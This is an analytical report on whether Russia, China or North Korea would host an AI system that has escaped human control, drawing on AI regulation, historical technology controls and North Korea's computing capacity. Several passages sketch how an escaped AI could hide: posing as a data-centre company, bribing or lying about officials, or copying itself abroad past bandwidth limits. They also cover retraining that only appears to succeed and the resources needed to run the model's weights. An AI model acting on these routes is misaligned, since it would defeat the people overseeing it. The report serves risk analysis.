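Russia relied for years on a national AI strategy, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, and on special legal zones where companies could test AI under relaxed rules. It had no general AI law comparable even to China's Interim Measures. In 2026, officials proposed broader legislation that addressed traditional values, limits on foreign models and state-approved models, all familiar themes in Russian policy.

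Vladimir Putin set out the main worry in November 2023, when he complained that Western AI systems ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture and called a foreign monopoly over such technology in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. Two years later he described domestic generative AI as a matter of national sovereignty and ordered a task force to develop it. A 2022 decree had already made protecting "traditional spiritual and moral values" a goal of state policy. Requiring AI to respect those values would hold it to the standard the state already applies to schools, films and publishers.

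Russia's wartime censorship laws have kept its chatbots cautious without a special law for AI. Since March 2022, the state has punished people and companies for "discrediting" the armed forces or spreading what it calls false information about them. Yandex's assistant Alice and Sberbank's GigaChat have often declined questions about the war in Ukraine or changed the subject. The companies have reason to avoid these questions, because any frank answer might be a crime, while a refusal only annoys the user. China's testing standard, by contrast, requires developers to prove that their models can discuss permitted political topics.

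The most relevant Russian document on AI that acts is a voluntary ethics code that Sberbank, Yandex and other large organisations signed in October 2021. It calls for human supervision of AI and says people should not hand moral responsibility to a machine. A passage on self-improving AI asks signatories to help identify threats from "strong" AI and places the use of such technology under state control.

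That passage is ambiguous. It rules out a private company running a superhuman AI without the Kremlin's knowledge, but not the Kremlin running one itself. An official who wanted to keep a barely controllable system could argue that the code rightly leaves it to the Kremlin.

Russia has been less willing than most states to accept limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it voted with Belarus and North Korea against a United Nations resolution on these weapons that 166 countries supported. Moscow has long argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. The vote shows that Russia wants to make those decisions alone, without outside inspection. That doesn't mean it would tolerate an AI with its own aims, because an autonomous weapon still pursues a target that somebody gave it.

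Russia's rules therefore provide little evidence that its officials fear AI agents specifically. They show that officials strongly dislike foreign systems and speech the state cannot manage. This could be because Russian officials are less worried than Chinese ones, or because Russia has fewer advanced models to worry about.

### How different are the rules in democracies?

Authoritarian states require humans to stay in charge of AI, but elected governments have written similar rules, and some of those are stricter. The requirement is therefore weak evidence about how dictators in particular think.

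The European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to include a stop button or an equivalent way for a human to stop the system. Mills notes that the EU has postponed the deadlines for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies that make the most capable general models can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the code lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Geopolitechs compares the three kinds of decision in China's agent rules to Europe's discussions of "meaningful human control".

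California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Companies must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and penalties can reach $1 million. When *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* used SB 53 as its benchmark for Chinese lawmakers, China had no equally direct legal duty concerning escaped models.

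Other governments have chosen softer methods. At the White House on 29 September 2026, heads of several American technology companies signed frontier commitments, which Xinhua noted are voluntary. Singapore's framework for agents, issued in January 2026, is also voluntary, according to HackerNoon's *Agentic AI governance frameworks 2026*. Both seem about as binding as the Chinese Opinions, though China's regulators have stronger informal ways to make companies follow advice.

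Democracies also exempt their armed forces from AI rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a European defence ministry from keeping a hard-to-control AI in a closed facility, just as the Interim Measures would not stop a Chinese general. Parliaments, courts and journalists might stop the ministry, but China does not have them in the same form.

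China's and Russia's AI rules differ from those of democracies mainly in how they regulate speech. No major democracy requires chatbots to uphold an official ideology as a condition of public release. A 2025 American executive order against "woke AI" comes closest, but it covers only models that the federal government buys. So the distinctively authoritarian rules, those on speech, have the least to do with hosting an agent.

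### From content rules to a closed data centre

If a Chinese military research institute ran an uncontrolled AI system in a guarded building, with no public website or customers, it would not have to test the system's answers on core socialist values, file its algorithm or label its output. Rulers censor chatbots because millions of citizens might read what they write, and nobody outside the building would read this system's output. Censorship therefore does not by itself show that a government would refuse to host an AI it cannot control.

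The same rules support a better argument. Every Chinese content rule depends on a provider, a company with an address, a licence and managers whom the police can summon. The state disciplines the people responsible for the model and relies on them to control it. Chinese internet regulation worked this way long before chatbots, when the state held platforms responsible for what their users posted.

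China's highest court applies similar reasoning to damage caused by AI. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a provider of software-based generative AI is liable only if it was at fault, but that developers and providers of more autonomous systems have a higher duty of care. Nobody could exercise that care over an uncontrolled AI system.

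Such a system is therefore deeply at odds with the way China governs technology. China could still host it, because the institute could become the responsible party. The ruler could put a general in charge of the building and hold him accountable for everything the system did. This would formally complete the chain of responsibility, but the general would be answering for something he could not command, and he would have a strong incentive to report that it was behaving well.

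These rules also don't bind the ruler, whose choice matters most. A Chinese regulator can order a company to withdraw a model but can't order Xi to shut one down. When a ruler stands above the law, the rules are better evidence of what he wants from other people than of what he would allow himself. Many governments, for instance, punish citizens for hacking but employ hackers themselves.

Public calls for human control are also weak evidence, for the same reason. To illustrate with invented figures, we can start with even odds that a leadership would refuse to host an uncontrolled AI. A leadership that would refuse might have a 95% chance of calling for human control. One that would secretly accept might have an 80% chance, because it has good diplomatic reasons to say the same thing. Hearing the call should then raise the estimate of refusal from 50% to only about 54%. The estimate can rise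 much further only if a leadership willing to host would be unlikely to make such a call.

Decisions to give up something valuable in order to keep control of AI would be stronger evidence. Beijing would look much more likely to refuse an AI it cannot control if it halted a valuable military project because engineers could not guarantee that they could shut the AI down, or if it applied a shutdown requirement to the army and punished a senior officer for ignoring it. Neither is publicly known to have happened, although both could happen in secret.

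The way Chinese organisations use agents today provides some evidence of this kind. A guide by the Chinese industry alliance AIIA (2026) to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model operate a computer, describes pilot projects in finance, manufacturing and government. These projects run on private installations, isolated from outside networks and with as few permissions as possible. Organisations that choose these restrictions accept a less useful agent in exchange for more control. But they are also protecting themselves from hackers, and a government office that restricts an ordinary agent gives up much less than a ruler who refuses an extraordinarily capable one.

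The clearest pattern in both countries is distrust of foreign AI. China's Interim Measures let the authorities block foreign services that break Chinese rules, and its Opinions on agents promote domestic chips, operating systems and software. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Putin's speeches about foreign AI have a similar tone.

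An American system that sought shelter in Beijing or Moscow would therefore meet hostility for reasons unrelated to its autonomy. Chen's warning also accurately describes what the system could do to another country's infrastructure, so his ministry might want to study it before destroying it. That would be dangerous, because a study that produced useful results could continue for years.

The existing rules could matter most if a Chinese model escaped its developers' control. Its origin would not count against it, as a foreign model's would, but the rules give its developers duties and the regulator a reason to investigate. They also give the developers a reason to hide the escape. If greater autonomy means a higher duty of care, a company that reports a runaway agent is supplying evidence against itself. TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 set out how organisations should classify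 and respond to AI security incidents, but engineers still have to decide whether what they have seen is an incident.

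## When a useful technology has threatened control, which has won?

Authoritarian governments' treatment of earlier technologies is better evidence than their AI rules, because refusing a useful machine meant giving up its benefits. Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class. The best-documented cases come from the Soviet Union and China, whose rulers wanted modern technology but also policed what people could read, copy and send.

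### Soviet photocopiers

The KGB, the Soviet security service, could trace a typed page to the machine that produced it. Mikoyan (2001) recalls in *Eroding the Soviet “Culture of Secrecy”* that offices and shops had to give their local KGB branch a sample of the type from every typewriter. The KGB once traced an illegal political journal to a typewriter belonging to the secretary of a research institute's director. Its writers had made only a few dozen copies, but five or six young people went to jail for a year.

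Photocopiers threatened this system because they could produce banned texts quickly and in bulk. The KGB could not stop state bodies and research institutes from importing the machines, so from the early 1960s it and the party's propaganda department imposed special procedures. Mikoyan, who edited a magazine about Latin America, needed an institute's director or deputy director to sign a form before he could copy an article. Later, he was allowed to sign the forms himself.

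The controls worked poorly. Print-room staff took bribes to copy philosophy and song lyrics, and when the director strictly forbade this, the bribes went up. KGB agents sometimes tested offices by trying to use the machines without a pass. They often succeeded, and their superiors then reprimanded the offices. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* describes similar controls at a Soviet newspaper. Copying required written permission, and the six copiers were in a back office that was locked at night, but staff got in after hours.

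Both accounts are anecdotal, but they agree that the Soviet state wanted copiers enough to accept them even though it knew people evaded its controls. Mikoyan thinks discipline may have been strict only inside the KGB and the party's central offices.

### Soviet computers and the network that failed

In January 1985 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body, approved a programme to modernise the economy with computers and backed a plan to put up to 10 million personal computers into schools over about a decade. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) called the spread of personal computers a potentially serious threat to party control. A computer with a printer could transform *samizdat*, the underground copying of banned writing, and a factory manager could use one to challenge the planners' production targets. Some officials resisted the plan to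 keep the state's monopoly on information. Others preferred large shared computers, which were easier to supervise.

The Soviet leadership went ahead with its plan to put computers in schools despite political fears, and the CIA concluded that shortages of equipment and trained teachers were a bigger obstacle than those fears. The first stage of the plan needed a million computers, but Soviet industry expected to deliver only about 1,300 to schools in 1985. At that rate the first stage would have taken more than 700 years. Schools without computers taught a "computerless" version of the new compulsory course. The main Soviet model, the Agat, was a slow and unreliable copy of the Apple II.

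The historian of science Loren Graham told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the Soviet system might be at a stalemate over computers. The CIA's figures suggest that the country would have had few computers even if nobody had feared them. Some of the control was also accidental, because poor telephone lines usually prevented Soviet computers from exchanging data. According to Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up*, this helped the state control information but held back computer science.

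The failure of a Soviet national computer network seems at first to be a clearer case of fear of losing control stopping a useful technology. From 1963 until his death in 1982, the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov campaigned for the All-State Automated System (OGAS, from its Russian initials). It was to connect Moscow to tens of thousands of computer centres in factories and manage the planned economy's information in real time.

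Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames the Soviet Union's failure to build a national computer network on competition among state institutions, rather than on censorship or technical backwardness. He points out that the Soviet military had working networks. In Gershon's interview *Questions for Ben Peters*, he describes the Soviet state as a set of fiefdoms whose officials were free to resist any reform that threatened them. When the Politburo discussed the network in October 1970, its two most powerful members, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were absent. The finance minister opposed the plan, which would have strengthened a rival agency, and the Politburo approved only a weaker version.

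A reviewer for Technology and Society praises this research but doubts that the network was ever realistic. Either way, OGAS is a poor example of a regime giving up a technology to keep control, because a working network would have given the central government more information about its own factories. The ministries that resisted it wanted to hide figures and protect their budgets.

An AI system that read every ministry's accounts would face the same opponents whether or not the ruler could control it. Officials might block it even if he wanted it, so their resistance would be weak evidence that he feared an AI he could not control.

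### The dictator's dilemma

The internet gave autocrats a harder choice. It helped firms trade and modernise, but it also gave citizens uncensored information, a cheap way to share it and a way to organise against the government. Rulers had to choose between giving up growth and risking stronger opponents, which political scientists often call the dictator's dilemma.

Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, used data from 1991 to 2001 to test whether the type of government affected the spread of the internet. She found that the internet was much more widespread in democracies in 2000, even among countries with similar income levels.

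| Countries in 2000 | Share of people online in democracies | Share of people online in autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle income | 6% | 2% |
| High income | Nearly 30% | 17% |
| All | 12% | 2% |

Milner then followed between 137 and 170 countries over time, depending on the statistical model, and allowed for income, population, urbanisation and other factors. She measured democracy on a 21-point scale. Each additional point multiplied the expected rate of internet use by about 1.03, so a 20-point move from one end of the scale to the other would multiply it by about 1.8 (1.03²⁰). That effect is substantial but much smaller than the sixfold gap in the raw figures for 2000. Much of that gap therefore probably came from wealth and other differences.

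Milner argues that autocrats have more reason than democratic leaders to slow the spread of the internet, and more power to do it. Jordan kept prices so high that fewer than 30,000 people were online around 2000. Cuba gave access to a few public institutions, and the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2003 that most Cuban internet use was in tourism and export industries. Myanmar went further and issued a decree in 1996 making it a crime to own an unregistered telephone.

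*Information Technology Adoption and Political Regimes* (Corrales and Westhoff, 2006) explains adoption by characteristics of both the country and the technology. According to Kock and Gaskins (2014), it tested whether democratic participation changes the effect of a country's wealth on internet use. The type of technology matters because a regime may welcome one information technology and resist another. It may welcome television, for example, because television lets a government speak to everyone without letting them answer.

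In *Internet diffusion and regime type*, Stier (2017) compared internet adoption across countries separately for each year from 1996 to 2013. Democracies led at first, but he found no significant difference between them and autocracies by 2013, and monarchies were ahead of democracies. Stier argues that autocracies adopt the internet as fast as democracies once its economic benefits outweigh the political risk.

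Autocracies that censored the press more heavily adopted the internet faster. Rød and Weidmann's *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (2015) studied up to 81 autocracies between 1993 and 2010, using a 100-point index of press censorship. Countries that scored ten points higher had about 0.3 percentage points more of their population online the following year, after allowing for how many were online already. Over ten years, a persistent difference of that size would add up to three points or more, and on average only about 5% of the population was online. The result held with censorship scores from three years earlier, which makes it less likely that the internet had caused the censorship.

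Rød and Weidmann's explanation is that rulers who already controlled the press expected to control the internet too, and to use it for propaganda and for identifying opponents. They also found no sign that the internet had made autocracies more likely to become democratic. If that finding is correct, the rulers who expected to stay in command were not mistaken, at least up to 2010.

### Filters before and after adoption

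Saudi Arabia waited to open the internet to the public until 1999, when it could route traffic through a central system that blocked forbidden sites. Less than 1% of Saudis were online in 2000, according to Milner, but Rød and Weidmann report that 15 million later had access, with no documented serious threat to the monarchy.

China connected to the internet before Saudi Arabia did and added controls as its network grew. It got a full connection in 1994, and in 1996 the government ordered all international traffic to go through state-approved gateways. Saudi Arabia could check each request on a few central computers, but Milner explains that China had too much traffic for this and would have needed thousands. The state instead made internet providers install routers that blocked connections to listed addresses. Other software searched for banned words.

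Police and companies also enforced China's internet controls. Milner cites an estimate of 30,000 officers who monitored online messages. In 2002 China required internet providers to sign a "self-discipline" pledge to obey its internet rules, and providers that refused risked losing access. The same year, researchers tested about 200,000 websites and found that China blocked nearly 19,000 of them. More than a billion people in China now use the internet.

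China's example suggests that authoritarian governments don't always insist on control before adopting a technology. When China connected to the internet in 1994, its leaders had reason to believe they could add controls later, and they were right. A ruler considering an uncontrolled AI system might assume the same and be wrong, because a government can block a website after it appears but cannot recall copies that an AI has already made of itself abroad.

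### OpenClaw in China

The same conflict between usefulness and control arose in 2026 over OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released in November 2025. The user chooses a model, and OpenClaw supplies the instructions, memory and connections that the model needs to read email, manage files or make bookings. Because OpenClaw has such broad access, a malicious website can trick it into leaking passwords or deleting data.

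In March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one Friday afternoon for help installing the program (Gordon, 2026, *‘Raise a lobster’*, Fortune). The article's title comes from Chinese slang for using the program, which has a lobster logo. Engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) for a home installation, and would also remove the program for a fee if customers grew nervous about it.

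Local governments offered money. Wuxi, near Shanghai, promised up to 5 million yuan ($730,000) for advances in robotics and industry that used OpenClaw. Reports differ on how much Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, offered. Gordon describes grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for one-person companies. China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*, drawing on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes the 10 million as investment in return for shares in selected projects, alongside subsidies of up to 40% of a project's cost. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* gives a maximum subsidy of 2 million yuan ($289,000). These may be separate parts of one package. Longgang's draft was still open for public comment, so its figures are offers, not spending.

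On Wednesday 11 March, Bloomberg reported that the central government had warned its agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on work devices. The reports mostly describe warnings, though some headlines called this a ban. The same day, a vulnerability database run under the industry ministry published guidance telling users to give the program as few permissions as possible, limit its exposure to the internet and keep its activity logs on. The central bank said the financial sector should use AI in a "proactive yet prudent" way.

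Chinese companies were already selling their own versions, including Tencent's WorkBuddy, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Moonshot's Kimi Claw. On 12 March, the day after the warnings became public, SenseTime announced that it had connected its office assistant to OpenClaw. *Raising a Lobster* (Kalyani, 2026) explains that the big companies' versions replaced foreign AI models with state-approved Chinese ones and kept the data in China.

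These versions made OpenClaw easier for the state to supervise, but several appeared before the warnings, and the companies had a commercial motive. Kalyani points out that Tencent and its rivals had built more computing capacity than ordinary chatbots could use. An agent that works all day uses far more than a chatbot. The companies also depended on the state's approval, which gave them a strong reason to build a more governable OpenClaw, so the state did not have to order them to.

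Public enthusiasm faded within about a month. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that many people found the program expensive and difficult to run, and that official warnings led many users to switch to the Chinese versions. But no national ban followed. The Opinions of May 2026 promoted agents, and pilot projects in government and finance used OpenClaw on isolated machines.

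National targets help explain why nobody stopped the boom. Under the "AI Plus" initiative, which China's cabinet announced in August 2025, AI is supposed to reach 70% penetration in key industries by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Kalyani. The premier's annual report in March 2026 also mentioned intelligent agents for the first time. A few million yuan for start-ups is small compared with these industry-wide goals, and mattered more as a sign that local officials thought Beijing would reward them for moving quickly.

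### How well does the pattern hold?

These governments usually adopted the useful technology and tried to build control into it.

| Technology | Main danger to the rulers | Control they added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet photocopiers | Banned texts | Locked rooms and signed permission | Limited use, with frequent evasion |
| Soviet personal computers | Banned texts and rival economic data | Supporters of control favoured shared machines | Official support, but very few computers |
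| OGAS | Loss of ministries' power | None needed | Rival ministries weakened it |
| Internet in China | Uncensored news and organised opposition | State gateways, filters and liable companies | Mass adoption |
| OpenClaw in China | Leaked data and hijacked computers | Restrictions on state offices, domestic versions | Rapid adoption outside the state |

This list is short, and it over-represents famous conflicts because historians rarely write about the many machines that dictators adopted without hesitation. The Soviet computers and OGAS are also weak evidence of how fear affects adoption, because shortages held back the computers and rivalry held back OGAS.

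Soviet leaders kept risky technologies close to the core of the state, while the OpenClaw episode suggests that rulers keep them furthest from it. The Soviet military had computer networks that civilians lacked. Mikoyan recalls that translations of Western political books went to about 20 to 500 people, and that the most dangerous titles reached only the party's top leaders. Photocopiers and foreign books threatened the regime when ordinary citizens had them, so the leaders kept them for themselves. By contrast, an AI agent that can read and send files is most dangerous where the files are most secret, so China's government let students use OpenClaw and warned its ministries against it.

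An uncontrolled AI system would be dangerous in the second way, which gives a ruler reason to keep it out of the centre of government. But a ministry gave up very little by keeping OpenClaw out, since officials could still answer their own email. Most of what an escaped AI could offer a ruler is useful only near the centre, so he would lose most of the benefit by keeping it at a safe distance.

The cases are also stronger evidence that rulers adopt technologies they can control than that they refuse technologies they cannot. Russia's treatment of the messaging app Telegram is a better test of refusal. In April 2018 Russia tried to block Telegram because the company would not hand over its encryption keys. The regulator blocked millions of internet addresses and disrupted unrelated services, but the app kept working. Officials continued to use it, and the government lifted the ban in June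 2020. Russia restricted calls on Telegram in August 2025, when it had a state-backed messenger called Max to promote.

So an authoritarian government can tolerate a popular technology it does not control for years, and may turn against it when a substitute appears that it can control more easily. But Russia tolerated Telegram because it had failed to remove the app. A government hosting an AI system would have to choose to supply it with chips and electricity, and pay for them.

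Substitutes matter in China too. Chinese companies produced their own versions of OpenClaw within weeks because Steinberger had published the code and Chinese AI models were good enough to run it. Beijing officials would probably look for a similar substitute if an escaped AI offered its services.

### What would count as control?

Officials in these cases often settled for the appearance of control, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems that a government would refuse an AI system it could not build control into. A locked door and a signed form satisfied the rules on Soviet copiers, even though staff got in at night. When KGB agents exposed the weakness, the usual result was a reprimand.

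Such a government might also put an escaped AI in a guarded building, require two signatures for every request and record the system as controlled. Or its engineers might retrain a copy until it behaved well in tests, much as Chinese companies adapted OpenClaw by replacing its foreign models. If the retraining only seemed to work, the government would be hosting a system it had wrongly approved.

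Imperfect controls were good enough for copiers and websites because each failure did little harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control works 99% of the time. If people try to make 10,000 forbidden photocopies, about 100 get through, and the regime survives. If an AI system has a 99% chance of staying contained each month, its chance of staying contained for five years is about 55% (0.99⁶⁰), and a single failure could be permanent. Officials used to censorship may not notice the difference, because 99% is excellent by their usual standards.

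Stier's results suggest another reason not to treat an early refusal as final. Autocracies held back from the internet at first, then caught up as its benefits became obvious. They could also copy methods of control from one another. If one government hosted an uncontrolled AI and visibly benefited for a few years, others might worry less about hosting one, even though those years would be weak evidence that the arrangement was safe.

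### Could local officials act against the centre?

Longgang and Wuxi were offering money for OpenClaw projects in the same weeks that central agencies were warning their own staff about it. The warnings did not forbid these offers, and China Policy notes that the central government had no unified policy on OpenClaw at the time and seemed to be tacitly allowing local experiments. A state-backed computing network also gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, the units of text that AI models process, for two weeks.

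Officials also sometimes disobey outright, and one case involved the same resources an AI system would need. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, supported a cryptocurrency-mining company from 2017 to 2021 while the central government was turning against the industry. The company reportedly ran more than 160,000 machines and at one point used about a tenth of the city's electricity. Xiao had officials disguise this electricity use in the statistics. In August 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

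The case shows that a Chinese official could give a large, energy-intensive computing operation electricity and political cover for several years. He did not need to understand what the machines did, only that they brought in investment and bribes. An AI system that could earn money and hire human agents might present itself as an ordinary data-centre company. A local party chief trying to meet an "AI Plus" target would have a respectable reason to welcome the company without knowing that an AI ran it.

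A local official who knew what he was hosting would run a much greater risk than Xiao did, because Beijing has called for human control of AI and rivals in the province would gain by exposing him. He also could not offer what a national ruler could, such as an army or diplomatic protection. The arrangement would probably last only until Beijing found out. Electricity use on the scale of Xiao's miners is hard to hide for long, but a smaller system using a few hundred chips inside a legitimate data centre would be far less conspicuous.

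## Does North Korea's isolation keep such a system out?

North Korea's isolation could mean that its leader, Kim Jong Un, would refuse to host an AI agent that nobody controls, that he could not run one, or that he could host one more safely than other rulers. The country keeps almost all of its people off the internet, which suggests that it would never admit such an agent. But its hackers steal more cryptocurrency than any other country's, and an escaped AI system could be very useful to them.

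### Who goes online, and who watches

Most North Koreans who use a network use the Kwangmyong, a censored domestic intranet. Fewer than 10,000 of the country's roughly 26 million people could use the global internet in January 2024, according to figures in Daily NK, a news site about North Korea. Digital Watch's *New research reveals realities of going online in North Korea* summarises testimony that some foreigners and a handful of families with ties to Kim have full access. A few thousand officials, researchers and computing students use a monitored version.

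Monitored users in North Korea (the DPRK) must state the purpose, date and time of each session and get approval from three separate authorities, according to *Internet Freedom in the DPRK* by the South Korean human rights group PSCORE. Kim Suk Han, a former user, told the group that a librarian sat between two users and watched both screens. Every five minutes the screen froze until the librarian gave a fingerprint. Sessions lasted one hour, and a state security officer was always present.

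Phones are much more common, with 7.51 million mobile connections in January 2024, but they record what their users do. *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) describes a phone that took a screenshot every five minutes for officials to review and replaced popular South Korean words with approved ones. The state's computer operating system, Red Star, lets the authorities trace which devices a memory stick has been plugged into, according to PSCORE's *Digital Life & Digital Rights*. Under a December 2020 law, people who distribute South Korean films or songs can face forced labour or death.

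Daily life is nevertheless becoming more digital. 38 North's *More Than Smartphones* (2026) reports that even vegetable sellers in Pyongyang now accept payment by phone. Each payment links the buyer to a place and time.

North Korea has few connections to the outside world. Its only internet provider had 1,024 addresses in 2015, according to APNIC's *The Internet in North Korea*, and the same number in 2025, according to Internet Society's *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA*. Many universities elsewhere have 65,536. Two fibre-optic cables carry the country's traffic, one to China and one to Russia, according to Xataka On's *North Korea Lost Internet Access This Weekend*.

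### What the state allows itself

In 2013 Kim called cyber warfare, along with his nuclear arms and missiles, an "all-purpose sword". *Kim Jong Un's secret cyber army*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes how officials pick 150 to 200 gifted children a year, some as young as 11, to study computer science. The best go to top universities, and a few of those become military hackers. South Korean intelligence estimated in 2024 that North Korea's cyber operations employed about 8,400 people.

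TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 thefts between 2017 and October 2026. Thefts in 2026 account for $7.4 billion, most of it from one attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October. The attackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. That equals 22% of North Korea's economic output in 2025, according to Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, but North Korea denied involvement.

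The state also sends IT workers abroad, where they pose as ordinary freelancers and take remote jobs with foreign companies. They earned an estimated $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024, according to CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*.

Some of these operatives already use foreign AI models. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that a North Korean hacking group had used OpenAI's models to research defence experts, write simple code and draft deceptive emails. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean IT workers had used its model Claude to get and keep jobs at large American companies, although some could not write basic code or professional English without it. The evidence that AI helps with the largest thefts is weaker. TRM Labs, quoted by Lee, wrote in April 2026 that its analysts had "begun to speculate"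 about it.

North Korea was researching AI before the current boom. The Stimson Center's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (2024) traces the country's work on fingerprint recognition to the late 1990s and finds that its international airport uses facial recognition. North Korean researchers have also published work on AI for war games.

Kim has taken a personal interest in military AI. In March 2025 he watched tests of attack drones that state media described as equipped with AI, and that September he called AI a top priority for the drone programme. A year later he asked for more AI and automation in weapons (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). On 29 October 2026 he visited a drone exhibition and demanded "absolute superiority" in the technology (AsiaOne, 2026, *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use*).

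Like Russia's vote on autonomous weapons, these statements do not show that he would accept weapons with aims of their own.

North Korea has therefore combined strict control of the public with bold use of technology by the state. Baek (2024) argues in *Digital Architecture of Control* that technology is central to the regime's efforts to strengthen its totalitarian system. On that view, the censored phones and the hacking units are part of the same policy.

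### Does North Korea refuse whatever it cannot watch?

PSCORE calls the country's approach "Control First, Then Use". An AI system that the government cannot control would not meet that condition. The rules in the internet room work because a librarian can follow what a person reads in the five minutes between fingerprint checks, but an AI agent can do far more in that time. The attackers who emptied Binance needed only about 20 minutes.

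A foreign AI would also bring in information the regime tries to keep out. An officer who worked with it could ask how people live in South Korea, and it might answer truthfully.

But the state already takes this risk with its hackers. It lets some of them travel to China, where they can use the internet more freely, and relies on rewards and family ties to keep them loyal. A hacking unit can receive up to 30% of the profits from a theft, and a successful hacker may get a flat in Pyongyang where his parents can live too, which keeps them within the state's reach. The hackers show that the regime will let useful people see forbidden information, but they are a poor precedent for admitting an AI system, which has no family to threaten and which the regime would have no hold over.

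The regime's use of surveillance also suggests it would refuse to host such an AI. The Stimson Center report finds that the state watches its own security services as well as citizens, apparently to make it harder for officers to take bribes. Cameras help because nobody can bribe them, but an uncontrolled AI could lie about the officers it was watching, or protect one who offered it more computing power.

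The ban on internet access is weaker evidence because, like China's content rules, it exists mainly to keep ideas from the public.

### Could North Korea run one?

Running a model takes much less equipment than training it. AI companies do not publish the size of their best models, so suppose that an escaped system has five trillion weights, five times as many as Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2. At one byte each, the weights would fill five terabytes. Nvidia's H200, no longer the company's fastest AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 36 of them would barely hold the weights. The model also needs memory to work in, so 64 chips in eight servers would be more realistic. They would draw about 100 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as 80 American homes.

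South Korean estimates put the North's electricity production at about 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 2,850 megawatts. The table compares this with the power needs of three operations. The middle row is for the servers North Korea could buy if it spent $2.4 billion and smugglers charged $800,000 for each eight-chip server. TRM Labs thinks the Binance attacker still holds that amount in assets nobody can freeze.

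| Operation | Chips | Power | Share of North Korea's average electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running one copy of the model | 64 | 0.1 MW | 0.004% |
| Running a fleet bought with $2.4 billion | 24,000 | 38 MW | 1.3% |
| Training at one of the largest AI sites | Hundreds of thousands | 1,000 MW | 35% |

North Korea could probably afford to run one copy of such a model, but it could not realistically train the model itself. Even running the fleet would be difficult, because smuggling 3,000 servers past sanctions is much harder than smuggling eight, and the country has few engineers who have run that many.

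Unreliable power would not keep such a system out. In interviews for the Stimson Center report, people who had left Pyongyang said they had electricity for only several hours a day, and some from rural areas said they had gone months without it. But the state gives factories priority, and it could do the same for a military data centre. A diesel generator could also supply 100 kilowatts continuously with about 1,500 barrels of fuel a year, and the United Nations allows North Korea to import 500,000 barrels of refined fuel a year.

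A slow internet connection would not keep such a system out either. The capacity of North Korea's links is not publicly known, but at 100 megabits per second, five terabytes of weights would take four to five days to arrive. A courier could instead bring them on a few disks. After that, the system would mostly exchange text and commands, which need very little capacity.

The slow connection might even help the host, because it would also slow an AI trying to copy itself abroad. If engineers limited the AI's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take about 46 days. That would give them time to notice, if they were watching and the AI did not send out a smaller version of itself.

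Poverty makes North Korea an unattractive host for an AI that is trying to grow, though it does not rule out hosting. The system could use stolen money to rent more chips elsewhere than the country could easily supply. But North Korea could offer protection, since it has nuclear weapons and no foreign police force can enter its data centres.

### Would isolation make hosting safer?

Isolation would let Kim cut off an AI with unusually little disruption. Disconnecting most countries from the internet would disrupt their banks, hospitals and businesses, so their leaders would hesitate. North Korea can lose its connection without much effect on its people, few of whom could have noticed two failures in 2025. In March an error in a routing record led many foreign carriers to reject the country's traffic. In June an outage cut the connections through both China and Russia, and researchers suspected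 an internal cause, according to The Star's *Experts* (2025).

But cutting the cables would not affect copies outside the country, and it would also stop the system from hacking foreign targets, which is probably the main reason Kim would want it.

Isolation from the world also does not protect the regime from an AI inside the country. The state is connecting cameras, payments and identity records, and the regime would be tempted to let a capable AI analyse them. A decade ago, an AI could have controlled little through North Korean networks. If Kim gave it access to those networks today, it could track his officials' movements and spending, and perhaps alter the records.

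Kim also has less to fear from foreign punishment than most rulers. His country is already under heavy sanctions, and its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to attack a data centre there. Thefts by a hosted AI would look much like the ones North Korea already commits. North Korea always denies responsibility, so other governments would learn nothing from another denial.

China and Russia could punish Kim Jong Un more effectively. They control the far ends of North Korea's two internet cables, and much of the country's trade depends on them. If an AI on North Korean soil attacked Chinese networks, Beijing could cut its cable and withhold fuel. Xi Jinping, who has repeatedly called for human control of AI, would find it hard to defend such a neighbour.

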